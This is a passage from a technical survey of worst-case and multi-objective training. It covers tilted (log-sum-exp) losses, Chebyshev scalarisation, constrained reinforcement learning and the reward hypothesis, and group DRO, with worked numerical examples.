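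The condition seldom holds when there are many tasks, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of tasks and there is only one sign to choose per task. For predictions drawn independently from a distribution symmetric about zero, the probability falls as $2^{-O(k^2)}$. The paper also includes an experiment on three of the seven outputs in SARCOS, a dataset for predicting the torques in a robot. Most of the 100,000 models fitted with random weights did well on one or two tasks, and a large part of the middle of the front was left empty. Two methods that search for a step improving all tasks at once found balanced solutions there. The theory covers only widths of 1 and $k-1$, so it doesn't establish how often larger, nonlinear networks have the problem.

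Experiments with larger networks have often favoured weighted sums. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) reports that specialised multi-task optimisers brought no gain over traditional optimisation in large-scale language and vision experiments. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) reports that adding the losses, with standard regularisation, matched or beat such optimisers. The researchers who obtained the linear-network results accept these findings, but point out that the convex theory offered to explain them does not apply to neural networks.

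More recent work suggests that the answer depends on how strongly the objectives compete. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a search for better harnesses, the software that turns a language model into an agent. On one benchmark, the Pareto front had only two points in early rounds, and by the last round one harness was best on both objectives. In *Learning Where to Steer* (2026), four ways of combining objectives reached fronts of the same quality.

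Weighted sums did worse on problems built to have a dented front. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) trained reinforcement-learning agents with 11 weightings on the concave version of Deep-Sea Treasure, a standard test problem. Weighted sums struggled to find solutions in the dents. A weighted maximum found several more but still missed part of the front, and both methods lost some solutions they had found earlier in training. The learning algorithm, as well as the objective, can therefore cause a failure to cover the front.

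Language-model developers face the same choice when they combine several rewards. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) lists fixed weights, changing weights, Lagrangian methods and weighted maxima among the approaches in use. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025), changing the weights during training gave better results on every objective than fixed weights did, and took fewer steps.

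### Bending each context's loss

The simplest repair replaces $\sum_k L_k$ with $\sum_k h(L_k)$, where $h$ is an increasing convex function such as the square (for losses that are never negative). Because $h$ gets steeper as the loss grows, raising a high loss increases the sum more than lowering a low loss by the same amount reduces it. In the three-model example, the sum of squares is 0.10² + 0.70² = 0.50 for both A and C, and 2 × 0.45² = 0.405 for B. Minimizing the sum of squares therefore selects B, which no weighted average of the original losses does.

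A weighted sum has straight contours, which cannot reach into dents in the Pareto front. The sum of squares has curved contours, which can reach into shallow dents, and the maximum has contours with a right-angled corner, which fits into any dent. Bending the losses moderately may therefore not be enough to reach every solution. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) uses a product of two objectives, whose contours are hyperbolas. The product misses some solutions, but the paper uses it because it is easier to optimise than an objective that reaches them all.

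Raising the power sharpens the bend. For non-negative losses in $K$ contexts,

$$\max_k L_k \;\le\; \Big(\sum_k L_k^p\Big)^{1/p} \;\le\; K^{1/p}\,\max_k L_k$$

so a large power $p$ behaves like the maximum. In the example, any power above about 1.44 selects B. Guaranteeing a worst-case loss within 5% of the best possible for 100 contexts takes a power of about 94. Even powers are also unsuitable for excesses over a threshold, since they would penalise a model for being far below the threshold.

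The exponential function avoids that problem. The log-sum-exp objective is

$$S_t = \frac{1}{t}\log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k e^{tL_k}\Big), \qquad t > 0$$

where $t$ (unrelated to the thresholds $t_k$) controls the bend. The sum is at least its largest term and at most $K$ times that term, so

$$\max_k L_k - \frac{\log K}{t} \;\le\; S_t \;\le\; \max_k L_k$$

A model that minimises $S_t$ therefore has a worst-case loss within $(\log K)/t$ of the best possible, whatever the shape of the losses. As $t$ approaches zero, $S_t$ becomes the plain average.

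| Model | Average | $S_t$ at $t=1$ | $S_t$ at $t=2$ | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or C | 0.400 | 0.444 | 0.485 | 0.700 |
| B | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.450 |

At $t = 1$ the bend is slightly too weak and A still beats B, but B takes the lead once $t$ reaches about 1.13. For small $t$, $S_t$ is roughly the average loss plus $t/2$ times the variance of the losses across contexts, so it penalises uneven performance. A guarantee that holds whatever the models are requires a much larger $t$. For example, to come within 0.01 of the lowest achievable worst-case loss across 100 contexts, the bound requires a $t$ of about 460.

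Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, use this function as a general training objective and call $t$ the tilt. Its gradient is

$$\nabla S_t = \sum_k v_k \nabla L_k, \qquad v_k = \frac{e^{tL_k}}{\sum_j e^{tL_j}}$$

Each step is therefore a step on a weighted average that gives more weight to contexts with higher losses. This is consistent with the claim that no fixed weights work, because these weights change with the model. Freezing them at their final values can undo the result.

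The two-tanh example shows how. At $x = 0$ the weights are equal, and with equal weights held fixed, $x = 0$ is a local maximum. When the weights can move, a step to the right raises $L_1$, which gives context 1 more weight and pushes the model back. For a model with one parameter, the curvature of the objective is

$$S_t'' = \sum_k v_k L_k'' + t\,\mathrm{Var}_v(L_k')$$

where the last term is $t$ times the variance of the slopes under the weights $v_k$. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, prove the corresponding formula for many parameters. In the example, the first term is −0.62 and the variance is 0.176, so the curvature turns positive when $t$ exceeds about 3.5. At $t = 4$, $x = 0$ is the lowest point on the curve, with a loss of 0.76 in each context.

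The 2020 paper tests the method on the nonconvex problem of compressing credit records into a few dimensions while losing about as much information for people with more education as for people with less. At $t = 200$, gradient descent made the two groups' losses almost identical and reproduced the worst-case solution that earlier researchers had found with a method that needs more computation. At $t = 10$, gradient descent reduced the gap between the groups but did not close it.

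### Weights inside the maximum

Chebyshev scalarisation (also spelled Tchebycheff) keeps the maximum but puts weights inside it:

$$\min_\theta \max_k \; \lambda_k\big(L_k(\theta) - z_k\big)$$

Here $z_k$ is an ideal value, at or just below the lowest loss achievable in context $k$, and the weights $\lambda_k$ are non-negative and sum to 1. With suitable weights, this objective can select any Pareto-optimal model, even when the front is not convex. If the ideal values in the three-model example are zero, equal weights select B. Weights of 7/8 and 1/8 select A. Its weighted losses are both 0.0875, while the larger weighted loss is 0.394 for B and 0.613 for C. The weights now control the ratio between the losses.

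The maximum has a kink wherever two contexts tie, which is often where the solution lies, and gradient methods tend to zigzag across it. For convex losses, reaching an error of $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ steps, compared with $1/\epsilon$ for a suitably smoothed version. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization*, therefore replace the maximum with a log-sum-exp. They prove that, under mild conditions, the smoothed objective can still select every Pareto-optimal model if the smoothing is weak enough (a large $t$). If the Pareto front is convex, any amount of smoothing works.

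Smoothing also removes a weakness of the maximum, which depends only on the worst context. Cortes and colleagues prove that a worst-case solution is Pareto optimal if it is unique, but several solutions can tie. With the earlier losses $L_1 = 1 + x^2$ and $L_2 = y^2$, every point with $x = 0$ and $y$ between −1 and 1 minimizes the maximum. Minimizing log-sum-exp instead gives $y = 0$, because lowering any loss lowers the sum. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) establishes a similar advantage for reinforcement learning.

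Lin and colleagues tested the smoothed objective on Office-31, a set of images from three contexts: Amazon, a digital SLR camera and a webcam. On average, the smoothed objective performed 1.48% better than separate models for each context, while equal weights performed 0.61% worse and the unsmoothed maximum 0.71% worse. It was the only method they compared that beat the separate models in all three contexts.

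On NYUv2, a dataset of indoor scenes with three tasks, the smoothed objective had an average gain of 8.54%, against 0.88% for equal weights and an average drop of 5.67% for the plain maximum. Despite this gain, the model was still worse on its weakest task, estimating the angles of surfaces, than a model trained for that task alone. Its mean error was 26.55 degrees, compared with 25.01 for the dedicated model, 28.15 for equal weights and 28.30 for the plain maximum. The plain maximum has the strongest guarantee but did worst, because the guarantee applies only to a minimum, and gradient descent on a neural network may not find one.

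The ideal values can also be hard to obtain. In *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a reinforcement-learning benchmark, smoothed Chebyshev scalarisation was the most robust method on highly nonconvex fronts, but the researchers had to estimate the ideal values during training.

### What bending costs with small batches

Neural networks train on small random batches. The average loss on a context's examples in a batch is an unbiased estimate of the context's expected loss, but exponentiating that estimate gives a result that is biased upward. Suppose a model is wrong on 45% of the examples in a context, with a loss of 1 for each error and 0 otherwise, and $t = 2$. The correct exponential is $e^{2 \times 0.45} = 2.46$. Estimates from single examples are $e^0 = 1$ with probability 0.55 and $e^2 = 7.39$ with probability 0.45, which average 3.88. Larger batches reduce the bias, but a rare context may have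 only a few examples in a batch, or none.

The gradient of a squared loss is easy to estimate without bias. The gradient of $L_k^2$ is $2L_k\nabla L_k$, so a developer can estimate $L_k$ from one batch, $\nabla L_k$ from another, independent batch, and multiply them. Log-sum-exp is harder because its weights also require dividing by a sum over all contexts. Li and colleagues keep a running estimate of each context's loss, use it to choose a context at random, and then take a batch from that context. In their experiments, tilted training took at most two to three times as long as ordinary training. Their worst-case bounds for the small-batch version grow exponentially with $t$, although moderate values of $t$ worked well in practice.

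Their version for groups also weights each exponential by the group's size. This weakens the guarantee for small groups, because a group with a share $p$ of the data can have a loss up to $\log(1/p)/t$ above the objective. With equal weighting, the gap is at most $\log K/t$. For the 56 Waterbirds images of waterbirds on land, $\log(1/p)$ is 4.45, while $\log K$ is 1.39 for the dataset's four groups. The tilt $t$ would therefore have to be about three times as large to give that group the same guarantee as equal weighting.

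It is tempting to avoid the bias by bending the loss of each example instead, since an average over examples is easy to estimate. But this is a different objective. If every example has a loss of 0 or 1, then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N e^{t\ell_i} = 1 + (e^t - 1)\times(\text{overall error rate})$$

and minimising it is the same as minimising the ordinary average, whatever the value of $t$. If the losses of A, B and C are error rates and the two contexts have equal numbers of examples, this objective never selects B. With a loss such as cross-entropy, bending does change the result, but it puts the emphasis on hard examples wherever they occur, including mislabelled ones in contexts that are doing well.

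Li and colleagues combine two tilts, one across groups and one across the examples within each group. They tested this on HIV-1 data with one rare-class example for every 20 common ones and 30% of the labels reshuffled. A positive tilt across the classes protected the rare class, while a negative tilt within them reduced the influence of examples with very high losses, which were often mislabelled. Accuracy on the rare class rose from 24.0% with ordinary training to 77.8%, and overall accuracy rose from 83.1% to 90.0%.

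## Why one reward function cannot rank agents by their worst case

Weighted averages failed in the previous section because the attainable set had dents. The attainable set has no dents when agents act over time and can randomize their actions, so suitable weights for the worst case always exist. But except in special cases, no single reward function ranks these agents by their worst case, and an agent trained with exactly the right weights can still fail in one context.

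### Policies, rewards and the reward hypothesis

In reinforcement learning, an agent sees the state of its environment, takes an action and moves to a new state, whose probabilities depend only on the old state and the action. Its policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function $R(s,a)$ scores every step, and a discount factor $\gamma$ (at least 0 and below 1) reduces the weight of later steps. The discounted total is the return, and the value of a policy is its expected return:

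$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

This setting is a Markov decision process with a Markovian reward, which depends only on the current state and action.

Each context $i$ has its own reward $R_i$, under which a policy $\pi$ has value $J_i(\pi)$. The worst-case requirement is to maximize the smallest $J_i(\pi)$. A threshold $c_i$ can be subtracted as before, since taking $(1-\gamma)c_i$ from the reward at every step turns $J_i$ into $J_i - c_i$. The contexts share one environment and differ only in what counts as success. If the state includes a label for the context, the agent can behave differently in each, and one policy can be best in all of them. The difficulty arises when the agent must behave the same way in every context.

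The reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton proposed in his reward hypothesis that maximising the expected total of one scalar reward can capture everything we mean by goals and purposes. If he is right, some reward should capture the worst-case requirement.

### What a single reward can rank

Skalse and Abate prove that if any single reward function can produce the required ranking, a weighted sum of the original rewards can too. Their proof represents each policy $\pi$ by a vector $m(\pi)$ that lists how often the policy is expected to take each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Under a reward function $R$, the policy's value is a linear function of these counts, $J(\pi) = R \cdot m(\pi)$.

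Suppose that a reward $R$ reproduces a ranking that depends only on $J_1, \dots, J_k$. Two policies with the same $J_1, \dots, J_k$ must tie, so they have the same $J$. The count vectors of all policies fill a solid region of the space they lie in, so any change in the counts within that space that keeps every $J_i$ fixed also keeps $J$ fixed. Since $J$ is linear in the counts, it must be a weighted sum of the $J_i$.

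A example with two contexts shows why the worst case is not such a sum. Suppose policy P has values (1, 0) in the two contexts and policy Q has (0, 1). Both have a worst case of 0, so they tie. A third policy, which chooses actions in each state in proportion to the average of P's and Q's counts, has counts halfway between theirs and values (0.5, 0.5). Its worst case is 0.5, so it ranks above both. But under any single reward, value is linear in the counts, so if P and Q tie, the third policy ties with them.

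Skalse and Abate's corollaries cover ranking by the worst case and two ways of ranking by thresholds. ConSat, one of the threshold rankings, is the usual form of a constrained problem, in which one reward matters only after another has reached a required level.

| Ranking | Which policy it prefers | When one reward is enough |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | The one with the higher smallest $J_i$ | One context has the lowest value under every policy |
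| MaxSat | The one that reaches more thresholds | Each threshold is one that all policies reach or none do |
| ConSat | The one with higher $J_2$ if both reach $J_1 \ge c$, and otherwise the one with higher $J_1$ up to $c$ | $R_1$ and $R_2$ rank policies identically, or no policy exceeds $c$, or every policy reaches it |

In the MaxMin exception, the developer knows the worst context before training and can train on it alone. The corollary omits another case where a single reward is enough, in which all the rewards rank the policies in the same order. If $J_2$ is always twice $J_1$ and both can be negative, neither is always lower, but $R_1$ still gives the MaxMin ranking. A single reward fails to express MaxSat for a simpler reason. MaxSat sorts policies into at most $k+1$ levels, whereas any reward that gives two policies different values also gives other policies every value in between.

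The theorem is related to one that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Harsanyi considered a group in which each member's preferences, and those of the group as a whole, maximise expected utility. He showed that if the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Here the contexts' rewards correspond to the members' utilities. Harsanyi's proof assumes finitely many outcomes and allows every lottery over them. An agent has infinitely many possible histories and can produce only some distributions over them, so Skalse and Abate needed a new proof.

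This result depends heavily on their requirement that the reward rank all policies. As they concede, it is trivial to make a policy that never randomises optimal by giving a reward of 0 for the policy's own action and −1 for every other. Such a reward is useful only to someone who already knows the policy. No reward can make a policy that needs to randomise the only optimal one, because under any reward each state has a set of best actions, and all ways of choosing among them are equally good. For example, no reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors equally often" the only optimal policy.

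Skalse and Abate explain their result partly by saying that a MaxMin agent may need memory. If each action earns one unit of either $R_1$ or $R_2$, the better choice could depend on what the agent has collected so far. But memory isn't necessary when the worst case is taken over expected returns. An agent that tosses a fair coin at every step has the same expected return under both rewards, and no agent has a better worst case. More generally, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) shows that for every policy, including one that uses the whole history, there is a memoryless randomised policy with the same expected visit counts.

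Memory can help if the agent sees the rewards it receives, because they may reveal which context it is in. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that even then, a memoryless policy is optimal if the set of possible rewards is convex and compact, but not always if the set isn't convex, as is the case with a short list of distinct contexts.

### A two-state example and the scalarisation fallacy

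A developer might give up on ranking all policies and ask only that training find the best one. Szepesvári uses a small constrained Markov decision process to show why a single reward can fail at this too. In a constrained process, the agent maximises the value of one reward, $r_0$, while keeping the values of other rewards above stated thresholds.

The example has two states, left and right. On the left, the agent can stay, which earns 0 under both rewards, or move right, which earns +1 under $r_0$ and −1 under $r_1$. On the right it can only stay, earning +1 under both. Set the discount factor to 0, so that only the first step counts, and require the value of $r_1$ to be at least 0. Suppose the agent starts on the left with probability 0.75. If it stays left with probability $p$, the two values are

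$$V_0 = 0.75(1-p) + 0.25 = 1 - 0.75p, \qquad V_1 = -0.75(1-p) + 0.25 = 0.75p - 0.5$$

The constraint holds when $p$ is at least 2/3. Since $V_0$ falls as $p$ rises, the best policy stays left with probability exactly 2/3, which gives values of 0.5 on $r_0$ and 0 on $r_1$. It is also the only policy that meets both of these values as thresholds.

Merging the rewards gives $r_0 + \lambda r_1$, where the multiplier $\lambda$ sets the penalty for falling short on $r_1$. The merged value is $1 - 0.75p + \lambda(0.75p - 0.5)$.

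| Multiplier | Policy that training selects | $V_0$ | $V_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Always move right ($p=0$) | 1 | −0.5 |
| Exactly 1 | Any $p$, since all tie at 0.5 | 0.25 to 1 | −0.5 to 0.25 |
| Above 1 | Always stay left ($p=1$) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the multiplier is below 1, the agent breaks the constraint, and if it is above 1, the agent obeys the constraint but earns half of what it could. The correct multiplier is 1, but every value of $p$ then gets the same merged reward, so training does not favor $p = 2/3$.

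The scalarisation fallacy is the belief that finding the optimal multipliers reduces a constrained problem to an ordinary one. The optimal constrained policy is among the best policies for the merged reward. But every ordinary problem has a best policy that never randomises, so if the constrained problem requires randomness, some policy that maximises the merged reward does not solve the constrained problem. Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays the three moves equally often, every strategy has the same expected result, but only the evenly random one leaves the opponent nothing to exploit.

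The coin toss between models A and C had the same weakness. Strictly convex losses would rule out such ties, but values in reinforcement learning are linear in the visit counts, so ties occur whenever the best constrained policy has to randomise.

The fallacy does little harm when a threshold is close to the highest or lowest achievable value. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) notes that one reward then dominates, so a merged reward comes close to the right answer. The randomness needed is also limited. With $n$ constraints, some optimal policy randomises in at most $n$ states, a result that Szepesvári takes from Eitan Altman's textbook on constrained problems.

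A developer may still want a deterministic policy, because it is hard to explain to a customer why the outcome was left to chance. Ruling out randomness makes the problem much harder. When randomisation is allowed and all rewards share a discount factor, the constrained problem is a linear program in the visit counts. But Eugene Feinberg proved in 2000 that deciding whether any deterministic policy satisfies the constraints is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. In his proof, the states are $N$ towns, and the agent gets a reward of one each time it leaves the first town. The constraints require exactly the return that comes from leaving that town every $N$ steps. A deterministic policy can achieve this only by visiting every town once before returning to the first, and finding such a tour is a classic hard problem.

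The guarantee also depends on where the agent starts. In an ordinary problem, one policy is best from every starting state, but here the right $p$ changes with the starting probabilities. If the agent starts on the left 90% of the time instead of 75%, the policy with $p = 2/3$ has a $V_1$ of −0.2 and breaks the constraint. Bounding each context separately protects against changes in the mix of contexts but not against changes within a context.

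### The right value without the right policy

The merged reward does give the correct optimal value, which makes the fallacy tempting. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the best constrained value equals the lowest merged value over all choices of multipliers, after subtracting each threshold times its multiplier. They assume that the rewards are bounded and that some policy satisfies every constraint with a margin. The result holds because the problem is convex in the visit counts, even though it is not convex in the policy's probabilities.

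In the two-state example, the highest merged value is $1 - 0.5\lambda$ when $\lambda$ is below 1 and $0.25 + 0.25\lambda$ when $\lambda$ is above 1. It is lowest at $\lambda = 1$, where it equals 0.5, the value the best constrained policy earns. As with the two parabolas, even a wrong multiplier gives a bound. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the highest merged value is 0.75, so no policy can have $V_0 = 0.8$ with $V_1$ at least 0.

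Paternain and colleagues concluded that solving this dual problem yields the solution of the original one. Two years later, the same four researchers qualified that claim in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021). They point out that the goal is to find a policy, not just its value. If several policies are optimal for the merged reward, finding one that also meets the constraints can be as hard as the original problem.

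Their example is an agent that patrols three regions. From region 0 it must go to region 1 or region 2, and from either of those it can stay or return to region 0. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of regions 1 and 2, and as much of the rest as possible in region 0. It can do this by choosing between its two available actions with equal probability, which splits its time equally among the regions. This policy also solves the worst-case problem of maximising the smallest of the three shares of time. A single reward function that gives each region a weight would score a policy by the weighted sum of its shares. Because the shares always add up to 1, equal weights give every policy the same score. With any other weights, a policy that spends a third of its time in each region is not optimal.

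### Changing the reward during training

In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) study objectives that are convex functions of the visit counts. These include the worst case, because the largest of several linear functions is convex. They show that for some of these objectives, no fixed reward has the same set of optimal policies. Their conclusion that reward is enough sounds like the opposite of Skalse and Abate's, but it holds only if the reward may change during training.

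Their method alternates between an algorithm that sets a reward in response to the policies so far and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains a policy on that reward. For the worst case, the reward is a weighted sum of the contexts' rewards, with weights that change over the rounds. If both algorithms perform well on average over the rounds, the average of the policies' visit counts approaches the optimum, with an error that typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt{K}$ as the number of rounds $K$ grows.

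The average policy can be right even if no single round of training produces it. In the two-state example, training could switch forever between always moving and always staying. If it chose staying in two rounds out of three, the average would be the right policy, but a developer who kept the final policy would have one that either breaks the constraint or earns only half the achievable reward.

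Moskovitz and colleagues saw this when training a simulated walker to keep its height below a limit. Learning looked stable when averaged over several training runs, but within a single run the agent swung between walking normally and lying on the ground. Averaging the networks' parameters doesn't solve the problem, because the resulting network does not behave like an average of the policies. Moskovitz and colleagues instead damp the swings with an "optimistic" gradient, which is twice the current gradient minus the previous one. Both the policy and the multipliers must use it, or the swings can continue.

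Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, prove that the latest policy converges under two methods. The first adds an entropy bonus that rewards randomness and a small penalty on the multipliers. Up to logarithmic factors, it may need on the order of $1/\epsilon^6$ updates to come within $\epsilon$ of the optimum. The second uses optimistic gradients and needs on the order of $\log^2(1/\epsilon)$ updates, though the constant depends on the problem. Either method can end with a policy that satisfies the original constraint if the constraint used in training is slightly stricter.

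An entropy bonus works because it adds the missing curvature. Suppose we give the two-state agent a bonus of $\tau$ times the entropy of its choice on the left. Each multiplier $\lambda$ then has a single best policy, $p = 1/(1 + e^{(1-\lambda)/\tau})$. With $\tau = 0.1$, a fixed multiplier of about 1.07 selects $p = 2/3$. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the bonus depends on the policy's probabilities, so it is not a reward for states and actions. The policy is also sensitive to the multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.00, the agent stays left half the time, which breaks the constraint.

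Skalse and Abate suggest replacing the minimum with a smooth approximation and following its gradient, much as with the log-sum-exp objective. Training can then still use a single scalar objective, although no fixed reward function produces it.

### Multipliers as part of the state

Skalse and Abate's theorem compares rewards on the same states and actions. If the agent can see more than the original state, the theorem no longer rules out a single reward. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use this freedom by adding the multipliers $\lambda_i$ to what the agent sees:

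1. During training, draw states and multipliers at random, and train one policy to maximise the merged reward for whatever multipliers it sees.
2. In use, start with all multipliers at zero and run the policy for a short period.
3. After each period, raise $\lambda_i$ if reward $i$ fell short of its threshold $c_i$ and lower it if the reward exceeded the threshold, but never below zero. Continue for as long as the agent is in use.

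Each multiplier tracks how far the agent has fallen behind on one requirement. In the patrol example, a shortfall in region 1 raises $\lambda_1$ until it passes 1 and becomes the largest multiplier. The agent then stays in region 1 until the shortfall has shrunk. The policy keeps switching between always staying and always leaving. Neither is acceptable on its own, but over the whole run the agent spent the required third of its time in region 1.

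Their theorem makes this precise under assumptions that include bounded rewards and a policy that satisfies the constraints with room to spare. With probability 1, the long-run average of each reward meets its threshold. The main reward's long-run average is within $\eta B^2/2$ of the best possible, where $\eta$ is the step size for the multipliers and $B$ bounds how far any reward can be from its threshold. In a larger test, an agent required to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four areas met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

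Learning for all multipliers in advance also makes the switches faster. In the patrol example, a comparison method that keeps retraining the policy as the multipliers move took roughly 8,000 training rollouts to change its behaviour after $\lambda_1$ passed 1, and the shortfall kept growing meanwhile.

This comes closest to combining the requirements into one reward, but it guarantees only long-run averages. Someone who depends on region 1 gets no service while the agent is catching up on region 2, even if the average is good. The agent must also be able to measure every reward during deployment. A patrol robot can record its own position, but a deployed assistant may never receive feedback on whether its answers were correct.

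### The axiom that a worst-case requirement breaks

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) prove that a Markovian reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step, can express a preference exactly when that preference satisfies five axioms. The preferences are between lotteries, meaning probability distributions over histories of what the agent saw and did. The proof assistant Lean has checked a formal version of the theorem.

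The first four axioms are those of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility:

- **Completeness:** the preference compares any two lotteries.
- **Transitivity:** it has no cycles.
- **Independence:** preferring A to B means also preferring a coin toss between A and C to the same toss between B and C.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

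The fifth, temporal indifference, requires that adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor, the discount.

Ranking by worst case violates the independence axiom of expected utility, which requires two tied options to stay tied when each is mixed in the same proportion with the same third option. If history A has returns of (1, 0) in two contexts and history B has returns of (0, 1), they tie with a worst case of 0. An equal mixture of A and B has expected returns of (0.5, 0.5) and a worst case of 0.5, while mixing B with itself still gives a worst case of 0. The other three expected-utility axioms hold, since the smallest expected return is a single number that varies continuously with the probabilities.

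Bowling and colleagues show that constraints can break both independence and continuity, and the two-state example shows how. Moving right from the left state earns (1, −1), staying left earns (0, 0), and starting on the right earns (1, 1). If the second reward, $r_1$, must average at least 0, staying is better than moving, because moving breaks the constraint. Mixing each equally with a start on the right gives averages of (0.5, 0.5) for staying and (1, 0) for moving. Both now meet the constraint, and moving is better because its first reward is higher, so independence fails. Continuity also fails, because the (1, 0) mixture is better than staying, but adding any further chance of moving makes it unacceptable, so no mixture of the two is exactly as good as staying.

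The usual argument for independence is that once the coin has landed, the outcome that didn't happen shouldn't matter. A developer who promises a minimum expected return in every context can reply that the promise applies to the whole lottery, where a gain for one context can make up for a loss in another. This reply is weaker if people have to live with a single outcome, as they do when the developer tosses the coin once and deploys the selected agent.

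Such a developer could instead score each history by its smallest return and then average the scores. This satisfies independence, because each history has a fixed score. It is also stricter, because the average smallest return can never exceed the smallest average return. A coin toss between A and B now scores 0. But this objective violates temporal indifference, because A and B have the same score, yet B becomes better than A if the agent first earns one unit in context 1. The agent must therefore remember what it has collected, the kind of memory Skalse and Abate had in mind. Bowling and colleagues' framework allows for this, because a preference that satisfies only the first four axioms can still be expressed as a reward if the reward may depend on the whole history.

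## Training against the worst context as a two-player game

Since fixed weights can fail, a developer can keep the maximum as the objective and let the weights change during training. Game theory treats this as a contest between two algorithms. One adjusts the model's parameters to lower a weighted average of the context losses, and the other adjusts the weights to raise it:

$$\min_\theta \max_q \sum_k q_k L_k(\theta), \qquad q_k \ge 0,\; \sum_k q_k = 1$$

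The inner maximum equals the worst-case loss, so this is the same problem in a form better suited to small batches. The objective is linear in the losses, unlike log-sum-exp, so for fixed weights a random example gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient, up to a constant factor.

### The group DRO algorithm

The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues starts with equal weights on the $K$ contexts and repeats four steps:

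1. Pick a context $k$ at random, with equal probabilities, and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply that context's weight by $e^{\eta_q \ell}$, where $\ell$ is the model's loss on the example and $\eta_q$ is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Take a gradient step on the example's loss, scaled by the context's new weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_k \nabla \ell$.

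The two parabolas from earlier, $L_1 = x^2$ and $L_2 = 4(x-1)^2$, illustrate the steps. Their worst-case optimum is $x = 2/3$, with weights of 2/3 on $L_1$ and 1/3 on $L_2$. Suppose the algorithm starts at $x = 0.8$, the best point for equal weights, with $\eta_q = 0.5$ and $\eta_\theta = 0.1$, and happens to draw contexts 1, 2 and 1.

| Update | Context drawn | Loss there | New weight on context 1 | New $x$ |
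|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0.500 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.640 | 0.579 | 0.707 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.343 | 0.537 | 0.816 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.665 | 0.618 | 0.715 |

In the first update, the weight on context 1 grows from 0.5 to $0.5 \times e^{0.32} = 0.689$. The weights now sum to 1.189, and dividing by that sum gives context 1 a weight of 0.579. The slope of $L_1$ at 0.8 is 1.6, so $x$ falls by $0.1 \times 0.579 \times 1.6 = 0.093$.

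Every draw raises the weight of the context drawn, but context 1 gains more per draw because its loss is higher. The shift in weight toward context 1 stops only when the losses are equal. If a third context had a loss that stayed 0.2 below the other two, its weight relative to theirs would halve after about seven draws from each.

Each context's weight is proportional to the exponential of its total loss so far. A small but persistent difference in loss between two contexts therefore keeps shifting weight toward the context with the higher loss. With log-sum-exp, the weights depend only on the current losses, so a small difference has a small effect however long it lasts.

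An earlier group DRO algorithm picked the context with the highest average loss at every iteration. Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings, and they attribute their own method's stability and convergence guarantee to its gradual updates. Their method's training time was within 5% of ordinary training's, because both spend most of their time computing the loss and its gradient.

### What the convergence theorem covers

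Let $\varepsilon_T$ be the amount by which the worst-case loss after $T$ updates exceeds the lowest achievable. If the losses are convex, the parameters have length at most $B_\Theta$, the loss is at most $B_\ell$ and its gradient has length at most $B_\nabla$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_T] \le 2K\sqrt{\frac{10\,(B_\Theta^2 B_\nabla^2 + B_\ell^2 \log K)}{T}}$$

Halving the error takes four times as many updates. If all three bounds equal 1, guaranteeing an error of 0.1 takes about 153,000 updates for four contexts and 790,000 for eight. These are upper limits, and training may need far fewer.

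The proof compares each algorithm with the best fixed choice it could have made in hindsight. Suppose the changing weights $q_{t,k}$ earn an average loss at most $a$ below what the best fixed weights would have earned. Suppose also that the changing parameters $\theta_t$ incur an average loss at most $b$ above that of the best fixed parameters. Then

$$\max_k \frac{1}{T}\sum_t L_k(\theta_t) \;\le\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t,k} q_{t,k} L_k(\theta_t) + a \;\le\; \min_\theta \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t,k} q_{t,k} L_k(\theta) + a + b \;\le\; \min_\theta \max_k L_k(\theta) + a + b$$

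The last step holds because a weighted average never exceeds the maximum. Both $a$ and $b$ shrink like $1/\sqrt{T}$.

This chain bounds the average loss of all the models that training passes through. Because the loss is convex, the loss at the average of the parameters is at most that average, so the theorem's bound applies to the model with averaged parameters. It does not apply to the last model, and in the example $x$ was still jumping between about 0.71 and 0.82.

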